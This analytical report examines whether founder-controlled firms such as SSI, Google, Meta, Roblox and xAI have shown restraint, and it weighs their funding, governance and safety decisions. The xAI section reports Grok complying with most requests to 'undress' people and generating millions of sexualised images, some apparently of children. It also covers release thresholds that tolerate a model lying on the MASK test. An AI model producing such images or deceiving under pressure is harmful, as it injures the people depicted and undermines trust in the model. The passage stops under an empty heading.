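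This makes the 2024 promise harder to interpret. If the first product is a learner that gains most of its abilities after release, SSI can't test those abilities beforehand. Patel pointed out that many copies of one model could learn different jobs and pool what they learned, and so become superintelligent in practice without anyone redesigning the software. Sutskever agreed that broad deployment could bring very rapid economic growth. He said there would be a strong force towards deploying such systems unless regulation stopped it. He did not suggest in that answer that a lab's founder might stop it by refusing to deploy them.

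Later in the interview Sutskever said that over the past year he had come to think it more important to deploy AI incrementally and in advance, and that this might affect SSI's plans. He argued that most people who work on AI cannot imagine how powerful it will become, so someone has to show them. He predicted that once AI felt powerful, governments and the public would want to act, rival companies would work together on safety, and all of them would become "much more paranoid".

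On this view, releasing a model could be the cautious choice, so SSI's first release, if there is one, will be hard to interpret. Sutskever could be giving in to investors or acting on a belief he had already stated. The date of the interview counts slightly in his favour, because he described the change of mind months before any report that investors were impatient.

Sutskever didn't present his own control of the company as a safeguard. When Patel asked what distinguished SSI's plan for making superintelligence go well, he said it was mainly the technical approach. He expected all the leading labs to converge on similar strategies for making AI safe. He also thought it would help to cap the power of the strongest systems or have some kind of agreement to restrain them, but he wasn't sure how to bring that about.

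### Can $3 billion compete?

Patel also asked Sutskever how SSI could tell which of its ideas were good without the compute that other labs have. Sutskever answered that $3 billion goes further than it seems to when none of it is spent on serving customers. Larger labs spend much of what they raise on inference, which means running trained models for users. A lab with products also needs engineers and salespeople, and some of its researchers have to work on product features. After those costs, he said, the gap between SSI and larger labs in money for research is much smaller.

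Patel replied that, by public estimates, OpenAI was spending $5–6 billion a year on experiments, not counting inference. At that rate, it spent as much in six or seven months as SSI had ever raised. The first part of Sutskever's argument, about inference, therefore could not explain the gap. Sutskever returned to his other point, that larger labs divide their research among many projects and types of data. If SSI spent $1 billion a year on a single line of research, OpenAI would have to split its budget equally among five or six lines for SSI to match its spending on each. That is plausible for a company of OpenAI's breadth, but OpenAI could also concentrate its money on one line if a rival's idea began to look promising.

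Sutskever made a better argument from history, that important ideas can be tested with little compute. AlexNet, the image-recognition network he helped to create in 2012, needed only two graphics processors. The experiments behind the transformer, the design today's language models are based on, used no more than 64. But he accepted that much more compute helps in building the very best system, so his argument applies only while SSI is still looking for its idea.

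Asked how SSI would make money, Sutskever said that it was concentrating on research and that the answer would "reveal itself".

### Nvidia's investment

That period apparently ended within eight months. On 27 July 2026, Nvidia and SSI announced a long-term partnership (NVIDIA, 2026). Nvidia invested in SSI and gave it access to Vera Rubin, Nvidia's newest computing platform. Sutskever said that SSI had research "worthy of scaling up". SSI wrote in a post about the deal that the money would let it multiply its compute by ten within 12 months (quoted in Dina, 2026, *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute*).

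A year earlier, Sutskever had told staff and investors that SSI had the compute it needed. The two statements are compatible if he meant enough compute for research, but they show that SSI's need for outside money grew as its research succeeded.

Neither company disclosed the amount. Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026), an article in an Israeli business newspaper, puts it at about $5 billion and total fundraising at $7 billion. FutureSearch also gives $5 billion for the deal but puts the total at about $8 billion, the sum of the three rounds.

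| Round | Amount | Valuation | Share of SSI sold | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | $1 billion | $5 billion | 20% | SSI for the amount, FutureSearch for the valuation |
| April 2025 | $2 billion | $32 billion | 6.25% | The Decoder |
| July 2026 | undisclosed, reportedly about $5 billion | undisclosed | about 16%, if the valuation was still $32 billion | Globes and FutureSearch for the amount |

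The percentages sold are calculated on the assumption that each valuation included the new money. Each round also dilutes earlier shareholders. If SSI sold no other shares, the founders and staff would have kept 80% after the first round, 75% after the second and about 63% after the third. Together they could then outvote the investors even if every share carried one vote. We can't tell whether Sutskever could do so alone, because nobody has published how the founders divided their shares or what Gross kept when he left.

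Before investing, Nvidia also got what the announcement calls "rare access" to research that SSI has kept from the public. The two companies will work together on Nvidia's present and future computing platforms. SSI can evidently show its work to an outsider when it needs money, and it chose an investor that sells chips to many of its competitors.

It is less clear whether Nvidia will press for a release. According to Globes, SSI would probably repay the investment by buying Nvidia's processors. Nvidia would then earn money while SSI is still training models, so it may be more patient than a venture fund. But it presumably also wants SSI to be able to afford the next generation of chips, and without sales SSI would need more outside funding to buy them. The deal also gives SSI a strong reason to stay with Nvidia, whereas the all-cash round of 2024 left it free to choose a supplier.

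The announcement still called SSI a "straight-shot" lab with one product, despite Sutskever's "Maybe" the previous November.

### The rumours of August 2026

In early August Gavin Baker, founder of the investment firm Atreides Management, said on the podcast *Invest Like the Best* that SSI planned to release its first model that month. According to *Ilya新模型要来了？* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, the story spread after Martin Casado, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, posted on 25 August that he had just been given access to a new model. He called it the most important release of the year but did not say who had made it. Later that day the AI commentator Andrew Curran passed on what he called an unverified rumour that a lab outside the leading group had made a breakthrough in continual learning, the ability to keep learning after training.

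People connected these hints to SSI. Andreessen Horowitz is one of its investors, and Sutskever had discussed continual learning in the Patel interview. On 26 August Globes reported that Baker, whose firm it named as an SSI investor, expected a launch by early the following week. It also reported claims that people close to Sutskever were already testing the model, and that it could update its weights, the numbers that determine its answers, while reading a document. SSI did not confirm any of this.

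FutureSearch's *Will Safe Superintelligence Inc. (SSI) publicly release or announce any AI model* (2026) found that SSI had still released no model, product, paper or public demonstration of its research as of 14 November. No report of a release had appeared by early December. FutureSearch gave a 5% chance of any public release or announcement before the end of the year. In its longer analysis, the most likely outcome through 2028 was that SSI would show the public nothing (42%), followed by a research paper or demonstration (30%). That analysis wrongly dates the Patel interview to July 2026, which makes Sutskever's softer position on releases look more recent than it was.

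Globes also reported that some investors were pressing Sutskever to show progress towards launching a product. It presented this as an estimate, named no source, and did not say which of the investors it listed were doing so. The claim is still plausible. By August 2026, the "couple of years" that Gross had mentioned as chief executive were almost over, so investors asking about a product would have been holding SSI to roughly the timetable he had given them.

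Baker's remarks may have added to the pressure, whatever he intended. If an investor announces a date and the lab misses it, people may conclude that the research has gone wrong, and the founder can correct them only by revealing something about the work.

### Having no product and withholding one

Nobody has published evidence that shows whether SSI had a model ready in August and Sutskever stopped the launch because he thought it dangerous. Baker may have been mistaken, the model may have needed more work, or Casado may have been testing another company's system. If Sutskever did stop the launch because of the danger, it would be a striking case of restraint under pressure from investors.

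It is hard to tell from any of SSI's history whether its founder would hold back. A lab with nothing ready to sell has not had a chance to withhold a product, and its founder has not had to choose between investors' money and other people's safety. A cautious founder and a reckless one would probably both have spent the first two years of such a project in silence.

SSI's lack of releases is only weak evidence that Sutskever would withhold a profitable but dangerous system. Suppose, using invented numbers, that someone starts out thinking it equally likely that he would or would not. Suppose also that SSI had a 95% chance of releasing nothing by now if he would, and an 80% chance if he would not, because a superintelligence would probably not be ready in either case. The lack of releases then raises the probability that he would withhold such a system from 50% to 0.95/(0.95 + 0.80), or about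 54%.

But SSI, with Sutskever's reputation and $3 billion, could probably have built and sold an ordinary chatbot or coding assistant. By choosing not to, it gave up revenue that many investors would have wanted, which meets the requirement of a real sacrifice. If Sutskever does have control, it may also have helped him keep to the plan after Gross left.

Safe Superintelligence's motive is the weak point in the case that it held back. One more chatbot of ordinary ability would have added little danger to a market that already had several, and Sutskever's stated reasons for not releasing one were partly about efficiency, since the company would spend no money on inference and divert no researchers to product features. His remark about the trade-offs of the rat race suggests he was also concerned about safety. But avoiding small products in order to reach superintelligence sooner would be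 a business strategy, and possibly a dangerous one.

SSI has also withheld its research. Keeping a powerful new training method secret could protect the public by preventing other labs from copying it, but it could equally protect SSI's lead. When Patel asked how to make models learn more like people, Sutskever said that he had opinions but that "not all machine learning ideas are discussed freely" any more, which sounds more like commercial secrecy than fear of misuse. If SSI has found better ways to make AI safe, it is withholding those from other labs too.

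### "As fast as possible"

SSI's stated aim is to advance capabilities "as fast as possible", and it has promised to keep safety ahead as it does so. Multiplying its compute by ten in a year is consistent with that aim. The safety promise could require Sutskever to hold back, but SSI has not said how anyone would know when safety had fallen behind.

Safe Superintelligence appears to have published no safety policy. Copies of its founding statement and updates page from the second half of 2025 contain no list of dangerous abilities to test for, no threshold at which it would stop training or withhold a release, and no mention of anyone outside the company who would check the results. FutureSearch found no new post on the updates page between the Nvidia announcement and mid-November 2026.

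SSI may have such rules internally, but published rules would still help us judge a founder's restraint, because they would show what he committed to before he knew how much money was at stake. If SSI's larger computers produce a valuable model in 2027, Sutskever can, without breaking any published rule, either release it as the gradual deployment he described to Patel or withhold it because safety is not yet ahead.

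## Has any founder-controlled technology company used its independence for restraint?

Google, Facebook (now Meta) and Roblox have all made decisions that look like restraint, and unlike SSI they had products, customers and revenue to lose. None of the five decisions examined here clearly meets all four conditions for counting as restraint made possible by founder control. Roblox's decision to check users' ages comes closest. It slowed the company's growth, and the founder kept to it after two steep falls in the share price. But several American states were suing Roblox at the time, so legal pressure may explain the decision just as well as the founder's independence does.

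### What Google's founders promised

When Larry Page and Sergey Brin took Google public in 2004, they argued for insulating it from outside pressure. In Google's *Founders' IPO Letter*, Page wrote that such pressure too often tempts companies to sacrifice long-term opportunities to meet quarterly expectations, a problem Stein had modelled 15 years earlier. Page said Google would not forecast its quarterly earnings and had enough cash to fund its own business. Google also had a dual-class structure, in which many existing shareholders held ten-vote shares.

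Page defended this structure on public-interest grounds as well as financial ones. He wrote that people need free and unbiased information, that Google therefore had a responsibility to the world, and that the dual-class structure "helps ensure that this responsibility is met". He cited newspaper companies such as The New York Times Company as precedents, saying that similar structures had let them concentrate on serious news when their quarterly results fluctuated.

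However, Page wrote under the heading "Don't be evil" that Google would be better off in the long term if it did good things for the world, even if it gave up "some short term gains". He usually expected projects to show some benefit within a year or two, and he tried to plan three to five years ahead. He never mentioned asking shareholders to give up profit permanently, as an AI lab would if it permanently withheld a profitable system.

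Neither founder controlled Google alone. After the listing, Page, Brin and the chief executive, Eric Schmidt, would together have 37.6% of the votes, and the executives and directors as a group would have 61.4%. Page expected his and Brin's control to increase as shares changed hands, but he also said that the three men settled their differences by discussion and consensus. Google's record is therefore better evidence of what insiders do when outside investors can't overrule them than of what one founder does when his colleagues can't overrule him either.

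### Google's withdrawal from censored search

Google used to run a search engine for mainland China, Google.cn, which censored its results as Chinese law required. On 12 January 2010 the company announced that an attack originating in China had hit it and more than twenty other American companies. Its investigation had also found evidence that outsiders were routinely getting into the Gmail accounts of dozens of human-rights activists connected with China. Google's *A new approach to China* (2010), an update from that March, cites this surveillance, the attacks, and attempts over the previous year to further limit free speech as its reasons for changing its approach in China.

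Google said it would stop censoring search results on Google.cn. David Drummond (2010), its chief legal officer, acknowledged in *Google's new approach to China* that this might well mean closing the site and possibly the company's Chinese offices. He added that executives in the United States had driven the decision without the knowledge of employees in China.

In March Google began redirecting visitors from Google.cn to its uncensored Hong Kong site. Chinese officials then threatened to revoke Google's licence to run a website in the country. According to Index on Censorship's *Google adopt “new approach” in Chinese censorship battle* (2010), Google announced a compromise the day before the licence expired at the end of June. Mainland users would see a page with a link to the Hong Kong site instead of going there automatically, and Google would still not censor what they found.

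Google's decision to stop censoring search results in China is the best evidence of a motive beyond self-interest in any of the five cases. The law can't explain the decision, because Chinese law required the censorship. The hacking doesn't fully explain it either, because a company worried only about its own security could have strengthened its defences and kept filtering results. Still, Google had accepted censorship until hackers attacked it, so concern for Chinese users had not been enough to make it stop.

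Google also made a real sacrifice, though its investors do not seem to have minded much. Its shares fell by $2.50 to $557.50, or about 0.4%, on the day in March when it began the redirection, according to figures quoted by China Digital Times. That fall doesn't measure the whole cost, because shareholders had known since January that Google might leave. Shares in Baidu, its main Chinese rival, had risen by about 50% since then, which suggests that investors thought Google was giving up something valuable to a competitor.

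Google may not have needed its supervoting shares to leave China. It probably would have needed them if large shareholders had demanded that it stay and the founders had refused, but a fall of 0.4% is not a sign of that sort of revolt. A company with ordinary shares and a popular chief executive could perhaps have left as well. The case shows that insulated managers sometimes give up a market for reasons other than profit, but it doesn't show that they needed the insulation to do so.

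### Google's delay on face recognition

In December 2018 Google said that its cloud business would not yet sell general-purpose face-recognition software, which other companies could have built into their own services. Kent Walker, Google's head of global affairs, said the technology needed careful consideration to avoid "abuse and harmful outcomes", Bloomberg reported. He said that Google, unlike "some other companies", was waiting until it had worked through the technical and policy questions.

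Google was giving up possible sales in a market its rivals had already entered, and it said it was doing so because the technology could harm people. But the commitment was vague. IAPP, an association for privacy professionals, noted that Walker did not specify which questions Google wanted answered. He also didn't say whether Google would bar the police or the armed forces from buying the technology. Without knowing the questions, outsiders could not tell whether Google would end the delay because it had solved the problem or because it wanted the revenue. SSI's promise to keep safety ahead of capabilities has the same weakness.

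Google's reputation was also at stake. Bloomberg described a rare consensus forming among researchers, activists and lawmakers that face recognition could be biased, could support mass surveillance and should be regulated. A company that expects regulation may wait for commercial reasons, to avoid building a product that might soon be illegal.

Other companies' behaviour gives further reason to doubt that founder control mattered. Microsoft, IBM and Amazon also limited police use of their face-recognition technology in 2020, and none of them had a controlling founder, so supervoting shares can't have been necessary for this kind of restraint. At most, protection from investors may have helped Google hold back earlier, before public pressure peaked, but nobody has shown that its investors wanted it to sell the product in 2018.

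### Facebook's promise to put security before profit

Zuckerberg already held a majority of the votes at Facebook in November 2017. MediaPost's *Facebook Chooses Policed Platform Over Profits* reports that he told investors that month he had directed his teams to spend so much on security that it would "significantly impact our profitability". Facebook (2017) also quoted him in its results as saying, "Protecting our community is more important than maximizing our profits."

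Few chief executives would say this to their shareholders. It is close to the position that got craigslist's owners into trouble in court, although Zuckerberg could easily have defended the spending as good for Facebook's long-term business. His wording also makes it clear that the decision was his, since he did not say that the board had weighed the matter or that investors had agreed.

The circumstances make the statement less impressive. The Associated Press' *Facebook Says Security Is "More Important Than Maximizing Our Profits"* reported that Facebook's top lawyer had spent the previous two days testifying to Congress about Russia-linked accounts that manipulated its platform. Executives from Twitter and Google testified alongside him. Lawmakers criticised Facebook for not doing more to stop Russian interference in American politics. Almost any company in that position would have promised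 to spend more on security, regardless of who controlled its shareholder votes.

Facebook could also afford the future cost. Investors heard about it alongside excellent results, with quarterly profit up 79% to $4.71 billion. Zuckerberg was offering to accept slower profit growth, which is much easier than giving up the company's main source of income.

It is also unclear whether the spending counts as restraint. Facebook paid more people to police its existing products, without withdrawing a profitable one or delaying a new one. That can reduce harm, as can an AI lab's spending on safety research. But a founder who will pay for safety work may still refuse to stop a release when the work finds a problem.

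Facebook increased its spending after foreign accounts had abused its platform and Congress had begun asking about it. Companies often learn about risks this way, which is tolerable when the first failures are small enough to correct. If the first serious failure of an AI system could be a catastrophe, a founder would have to hold back based on a forecast, before any scandal.

### Zuckerberg and the cosmetic-surgery filters

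In 2019 managers at Instagram, which Facebook owns, discussed whether to lift a temporary ban on photo filters that imitated the effects of plastic surgery. In the dispute, Zuckerberg's staff asked for caution even though the evidence was uncertain. The managers' emails became public in February 2026 at a trial in Los Angeles, in which a young woman accused Meta and YouTube of designing services that harmed her mental health.

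According to Reuters' *Instagram chief defends youth mental health decisions at trial* (2026), the policy, communications and well-being teams wanted to keep the ban on the filters while they gathered more data on possible harm to teenage girls. Nick Clegg, then the company's vice president of global affairs, warned that the company would "rightly" be accused of "putting growth over responsibility" if it lifted the ban. Zuckerberg and Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, preferred to allow the filters but not recommend them. The emails described this option as "a notable well-being risk" with a lower impact on growth.

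Instagram adopted the policy Zuckerberg and Mosseri favored. It kept its ban on filters that openly promoted plastic surgery but allowed others that altered people's faces. Mosseri testified that he had tried to balance all the considerations and that he agreed with the final decision.

Fortune (2026) reported in February that Meta had also convened a panel of 18 experts, who advised that beauty filters could negatively affect teenage girls. In court, Zuckerberg called removing the filters "paternalistic", according to WBHM's *Zuckerberg grilled about Meta’s strategy to target ‘teens’ and ‘tweens’* (2026). He said that allowing the filters without recommending them was a balance that let people express themselves as they wished.

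Zuckerberg gave a fuller explanation in a deposition shown to jurors at a separate trial in New Mexico. He said that he cared about not "cracking down" on self-expression and that the company had always faced a lot of pressure to censor its services. Anecdotal examples people had shown him did not convince him that there was "clear evidence" of future harm, Fortune (2026) reported in March.

Zuckerberg's defence has some merit. Adults use these filters too, and a company that banned everything its staff worried about would restrict a great deal of harmless expression. Evidence about the psychological effects of a single feature is also hard to interpret. Instagram accepted some limits, which presumably reduced the filters' use, and the executive who ran Instagram agreed with him.

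The main disagreement was about what to do while the evidence was incomplete. The well-being team wanted to keep the filters off Instagram until it knew more, but Zuckerberg wanted clear evidence of harm before removing them. An AI lab faces the same choice when a model gets worrying results in some safety tests and good results in others. A founder who applies Zuckerberg's standard will usually release the model, because clear evidence of a new kind of danger tends to emerge after people have started using it.

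Nobody has suggested that investors forced this decision on Zuckerberg. He could have kept the ban without risking his job, and the cost would probably have been small for a company of Facebook's size. Protection from investors was therefore not enough to produce caution in this case. People inside the company were concerned about growth, and Zuckerberg also gave reasons of principle, which sounded sincere, for taking the less cautious option.

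Founder control did not necessarily cause the decision, since chief executives without supervoting shares routinely overrule their staff. But it limited what the staff could do next, because Facebook's directors depended on Zuckerberg's votes. At an ordinary company, worried employees might have persuaded directors to overrule the chief executive, and the directors could have fired him if he resisted.

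### Roblox's age checks

Roblox runs an online platform where people, many of them children, play games made by other users. David Baszucki is its founder, chief executive and chairman. The company has supervoting shares that carry 20 votes each, all held by its directors and executives. The share counts in Roblox's *Definitive Proxy Statement* (2026) imply that these shares have about 58% of the votes but make up only 6.6% of the equity. Baszucki would need about 86% of them to have a majority of the votes by himself, or slightly fewer if he also votes ordinary shares.

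In October 2025, Baszucki announced in Roblox's *Q3 2025 Shareholder Letter* (2025) that the company would extend age estimation to everyone who used its communication features by early 2026. He made the promise while the business was growing fast. Roblox had 151.5 million daily users, and both that number and its bookings (sales in the period) were up 70% from a year earlier.

In early 2026, Roblox began requiring users worldwide to complete an age check, for example by letting software estimate their age from their face, before they could use text or voice chat. By the end of March, 51% of daily users had done so. Roblox's *Q1 2026 Earnings Shareholder Letter* (2026) describes how the requirement slowed growth. People who had not completed a check could not chat, those who had completed one found fewer people to talk to, and fewer new users joined. Roblox said the effect was larger than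 it had expected.

On 30 April Roblox cut its forecast of 2026 bookings by about 11%, from $8.28–8.55 billion to $7.33–7.6 billion. It attributed the cut to the continuing effect of its safety measures. Its shares fell by more than 18% in extended trading, Kachwala (2026) reported for Reuters.

Roblox continued anyway. It planned new account types that would limit younger children to milder games, and said that users who had not proved their age would get a restricted account without chat. By the end of September, 64% of daily users had completed an age check, including more than 80% of those aged 13 to 17. But third-quarter bookings were 12% lower than a year earlier, daily users were down 9%, and the company expected bookings to fall another 10–15% in the next quarter. The shares dropped 19% in after-hours trading, according to Mobilegamer.biz's *Roblox shares fall as it beats billings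 guidance but growth stalls* (2026).

#### How much did the checks cost?

The age checks did not cause all of this decline. Two games, Grow a Garden and Steal a Brainrot, had produced very rapid growth in 2025 that would have been hard to repeat. Russia banned Roblox in December 2025. The company also changed its recommendation algorithm to favour games that keep players for longer over those that earn more in the short term. It had warned in April that experiments with this change would temporarily reduce bookings.

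The April forecast is better evidence of the cost, because Roblox attributed the reduction specifically to safety. But a company whose popular games are fading has a reason to blame its safety measures instead, since that explanation sounds more admirable and makes the decline seem more temporary. Investors could not easily check whether the explanation was true, much as in Stein's model.

Roblox also expected to recover some of the loss. In its April letter, the company said that the safety measures would increase its long-term growth potential by allowing it to match games and chat features to users' ages. It had also concluded from the age data that it had more room than expected to attract adults, who in the United States brought in over 50% more per user than under-18s. It planned new chat features to revive conversation on the platform. If these plans work, the age checks will have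 been an investment that an ordinary patient company could also have made, despite the painful first year.

#### Was Baszucki protecting children or the company?

Roblox had strong legal reasons to act. Texas sued it on 6 November 2025, accusing it of misleading parents about children's safety from sexual predators. Louisiana and Kentucky had already sued, Florida was investigating, and the company faced dozens of private lawsuits, according to Bloomberg Law's *Roblox Accused of Child Sexual Exploitation in Paxton Suit* (2025). Texas also complained that Roblox relied on the birthdates users gave at sign-up. After Florida sued too, a Roblox executive said the company's new chat limits went "beyond what is required by law and what other platforms do", according to Bloomberg Law's *Florida Says Roblox Failed to Protect Kids From Predators*.

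Even if he was right about the law at the time, the lawsuits were partly about what the law should require of Roblox. The company soon settled with Alabama, Nevada and West Virginia. All three settlements require it to verify or estimate users' ages before they can chat, according to State AG Report's *Alabama, Nevada, and West Virginia Strike Separate Child-Safety Deals With Roblox*. Alabama's terms, published by the Alabama Attorney General's Office (2026), also require Roblox to report every February on the safety problems it has found and its efforts to fix them.

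Baszucki announced the checks about six months before the Alabama settlement, so he wasn't simply carrying out its terms. Roblox set aside $57 million for state settlements in early 2026, far less than the $950 million cut in forecast bookings. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because bookings are sales, not profit, and the settlements also brought other costs. More importantly, Roblox settled after it had introduced the checks. Without them, it might have faced much larger penalties, more national bans and a loss of trust among parents. The legal threat could easily have justified the policy on commercial grounds alone.

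Founder control may have mattered more for keeping the policy than for starting it. After Roblox lost a fifth of its market value in one evening, a chief executive without control might have relaxed the checks, and directors might have insisted on it. Baszucki did not have to worry about that as long as the holders of the supervoting shares supported him. But by then Roblox had also promised three states, in settlements, that it would keep the checks. From April onwards it is impossible to tell whether they survived because of those promises or because investors couldn't remove Baszucki.

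Roblox's conduct in places where it faced no lawsuit or legal requirement could help separate these explanations. The company applied the checks globally, which counts in Baszucki's favour. But a single worldwide system may be simpler to run, and regulators in many countries were considering similar rules.

### Verdict on each decision

| Decision | Who decided | What the company gave up | Stated reason | How long it lasted | Verdict |
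|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google ends censored search in China, 2010 | Executives in the United States; no founder had a majority alone | Much of its position in the Chinese search market | Cyberattacks, surveillance of activists and limits on speech | From March 2010; Google softened the redirect in June but did not resume censorship then | Genuine restraint, but not by a single controlling founder, and investors showed little opposition |
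| Google delays general face recognition, 2018 | Google's executives | Possible sales, amount unknown | Risk of abuse and harmful outcomes | No end date or published conditions | Control was not necessary, since companies without a controlling founder also set limits; reputation and expected regulation may explain it |
| Facebook increases security spending, 2017 | Zuckerberg | Some future profit, amount not stated | Protecting users from abuse | No end date | Fails on motive because of political pressure; Facebook also withheld no product |
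| Instagram lifts its ban on cosmetic-surgery filters, after discussions in 2019 | Zuckerberg and Mosseri | Some growth, by not recommending the filters | Self-expression and a lack of clear evidence of harm | The full ban was temporary | Counts against the argument: a founder safe from investors chose less caution than his staff advised |
| Roblox requires age checks for chat, 2026 | Baszucki, probably with control | About $950 million of forecast 2026 bookings, by the company's account | Children's safety and long-term growth | Since early 2026 | Closest to passing; the sacrifice is clear, but legal risk may explain the motive and the persistence |

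## What have founder-controlled AI developers done when a release was risky?

xAI, which Elon Musk controls, launched one model without a safety report. Its chatbot, Grok, later produced sexualised images of real people on a huge scale, after safety staff had warned managers of the risk. Musk looks like the kind of founder the argument for founder control relies on, because he has publicly called AI an existential threat since 2014 and has campaigned for stricter regulation. Anthropic, which no single founder controls, kept a powerful model off general sale for about two months because of what hackers might do with it.

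SpaceX's figures for Musk's voting power start in May 2026, three months after it absorbed xAI. His control over xAI's earlier decisions is inferred from his position as founder and chief executive, and from employees' accounts of how closely he ran the company.

### Grok 4's missing safety report

xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a system card, as it had with earlier versions of Grok (Nolan, 2025, *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*). Leading labs usually publish a system card, also called a model card, with each major model. It describes what the model can do, how the lab tested it and what dangers the tests revealed.

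Several labs had promised the White House in July 2023 that they would publish such reports. xAI had not joined them, but it signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. The signatories agreed to disclose what their models could do and which uses were inappropriate, and to be open about their risk assessments.

xAI had apparently done some testing. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety and advises xAI, said the company had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities, though he gave no results. Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, called the lack of reporting "reckless". Marks works for a competitor, but his complaint was reasonable: outsiders couldn't know which tests xAI had run, whether it had run them properly, or whether the results called for more safeguards.

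xAI launched Grok 4 in the same month that an earlier version of Grok praised Adolf Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler", for which xAI apologised. After the launch, the company found two related faults in Grok 4. When users asked for its surname, the model searched the internet and picked up the MechaHitler meme. When they asked for its opinion, it looked up what xAI or Musk had said on the subject. xAI changed the model's instructions and published the changes. The first fault depended on a meme that was days old, so earlier testing might have missed it, but testers could have found the second by asking the model what it thought about politics.

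Google and OpenAI had also released models before publishing their reports, so late reports were common in the industry. Releasing a model without a report is different from releasing a dangerous model. But investors' impatience does not explain the omission very well, because writing up tests the company had already run would have taken little money or time. A cautious founder in full control could have insisted on a report.

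### xAI's written rules for releasing a model

xAI published its first model card after the Grok 4 launch, together with a risk management framework, a document setting out when it considers a model safe enough to release. SSI has published nothing similar. ailabwatch, in *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a newsletter post on the two documents, argued that the framework would reduce risk very little.

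The framework set numerical limits for release, and xAI (2025) kept them in its December 2025 revision. Before release, a model had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry. It also had to lie less than half the time on MASK, a test that compares a model's answer to a neutral prompt with its answer under pressure to lie.

These limits were loose. If a model answers 4.9% of restricted questions and each attempt is independent, someone who tries 20 times has about a 63% chance of getting at least one answer. A model that lied on 49% of MASK's questions would also pass. ailabwatch's main objection was that MASK has almost nothing to do with the danger xAI was using it to measure, a model escaping human control. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* also points out that xAI did not say whether its model had met the 1-in-20 limit.

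xAI (2026) replaced the framework on 30 June 2026. The new version contains no numerical limits.

| Subject | December 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted biology and chemistry questions | Fewer than 1 in 20 answered | No published number |
| Honesty under pressure | Lies less than half the time on MASK | No published number |
| Hacking | xAI's models are less able than a human professional, so xAI relies on training them to refuse | Frontier models can already help attackers meaningfully, so xAI adds filters and monitoring |
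| General rule for release | xAI balances several factors; benefits may outweigh a risk that one test identifies | xAI proceeds only if it judges the risks acceptable, with a safety margin |

The new rule is stricter in one respect, since xAI must now find a model's risk acceptable before releasing it. But xAI doesn't publish a number that defines "acceptable", so outsiders can't catch it breaking the rule. xAI may still have numerical limits internally, because the new framework mentions risk tiers and thresholds without giving their values.

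Under both versions, xAI may temporarily shut down a system that makes a disaster more likely, but it doesn't promise to. The December version also treats public use as part of safety testing. xAI explained that because Grok answers people publicly on X, Musk's social network, the company can watch for problems and respond quickly. This resembles Patel's argument for gradual release, that engineers make products safe by seeing how they fail. This approach works for failures that are small and easy to see, but watching X would not reveal that someone had received help with a weapon in a private conversation.

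The law probably explains some of these changes. The December framework was meant to comply with a California statute on frontier AI, and the June version uses risk categories from a European code of practice. Musk might have approved the same documents without the statute or the code, but xAI had gone more than two years without publishing one.

### The image tools of winter 2025–26

xAI's handling of Grok's image tools is better evidence of how Musk uses his control, because former employees have described what happened inside the company. Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin, in *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users*, an investigation for The Washington Post, drew on internal documents and interviews with more than half a dozen former employees of xAI and X.

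According to their sources, Musk became a constant presence at xAI after leaving his government post in May 2025, and sometimes slept at the office. He wanted Grok to be more popular, and in meeting after meeting he promoted "user active seconds", a measure of how long people spent talking to the chatbot. xAI released flirtatious AI companions and instructed one of them, Ani, to expect the user's undivided adoration and to act extremely jealous.

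The company also relaxed its rules on sexual material. It originally told staff who rated Grok's output to skip such content so that the model would not learn to make it, but that had changed by the summer of 2025. One person who worked on the image generator often saw requests to "undress" someone and estimated that Grok complied with about 90% of them.

Safety staff at X repeatedly warned managers that the tools could let users make illegal sexual images of children or celebrities. X usually caught child abuse images by comparing them with a database of known ones, a method that can miss newly generated images. xAI's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, while OpenAI and other rivals had dozens in similar roles. In early December, three senior employees responsible for safety and model behaviour announced they were leaving.

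That month xAI let everyone with an X account generate and edit images. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit, estimated that Grok made about 3 million sexualised images between 29 December and 8 January, of which about 23,000 appeared to show children. The estimate is based on a random sample of 20,000 images, according to Stempel's Reuters report on a lawsuit by the city of Baltimore.

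Musk's posts promoted Grok and showed no sign that he was trying to contain a problem. On 31 December he shared a Grok-made picture of himself in a string bikini. As criticism grew, he posted about Grok's rising usage and its app-store ranking. Grok's average daily downloads were 72% higher in the first 19 days of January than in the same part of December.

xAI limited the tools in stages. On 9 January it restricted image generation on X to paying subscribers but left the separate Grok app open to everyone, according to Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026). Five days later it announced that Grok's account on X would no longer edit pictures of real people into revealing clothing, a change that Bloomberg's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026) reports applied to subscribers too. The Post found that Americans could still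 make such images in the Grok app. The first step would have passed for restraint if xAI had given up revenue, but it turned a free feature into a paid one.

#### What Musk and his critics say

Musk said in January that he was "not aware of any naked underage images generated by Grok". He said Grok refused to make anything illegal, and that when someone tricked it into doing so, xAI fixed the fault immediately. xAI, now called SpaceX Super Intelligence, told the Associated Press in November that sexual content involving minors was abhorrent and that it had promptly tightened its protections when people found ways to misuse the tool.

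In other accounts, Musk bears more of the responsibility. KEYT carried a CNN report in which a source with knowledge of the situation at xAI said Musk had pushed back internally against guardrails for Grok. According to The Decoder's *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns*, a former employee told The Verge that Musk deliberately made the model less restricted because he regarded safety measures as censorship. Both sources are anonymous, and the former employee may have grievances. But their accounts are consistent with each other and with Musk's long-standing public comments about "woke" AI.

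State attorneys general make a similar case. In January, California's attorney general ordered xAI to stop and to report within five days on what it was doing (California Department of Justice, *Attorney General Bonta Sends Cease and Desist Letter to xAI*). Virginia and Oregon sued Musk's companies in November (Rankin, 2026, *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images*). Virginia's attorney general, Jay Jones, alleged that the companies had removed standard safeguards to win users for a product that was behind its rivals. New Mexico named Musk himself as a defendant on 1 December (Willis, 2026, *New Mexico sues Elon Musk, xAI over Grok images of children*). These are allegations, and the Virginia and Oregon complaints rely heavily on news reports, so they add little independent evidence about Musk's role.

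#### Who was in a hurry?

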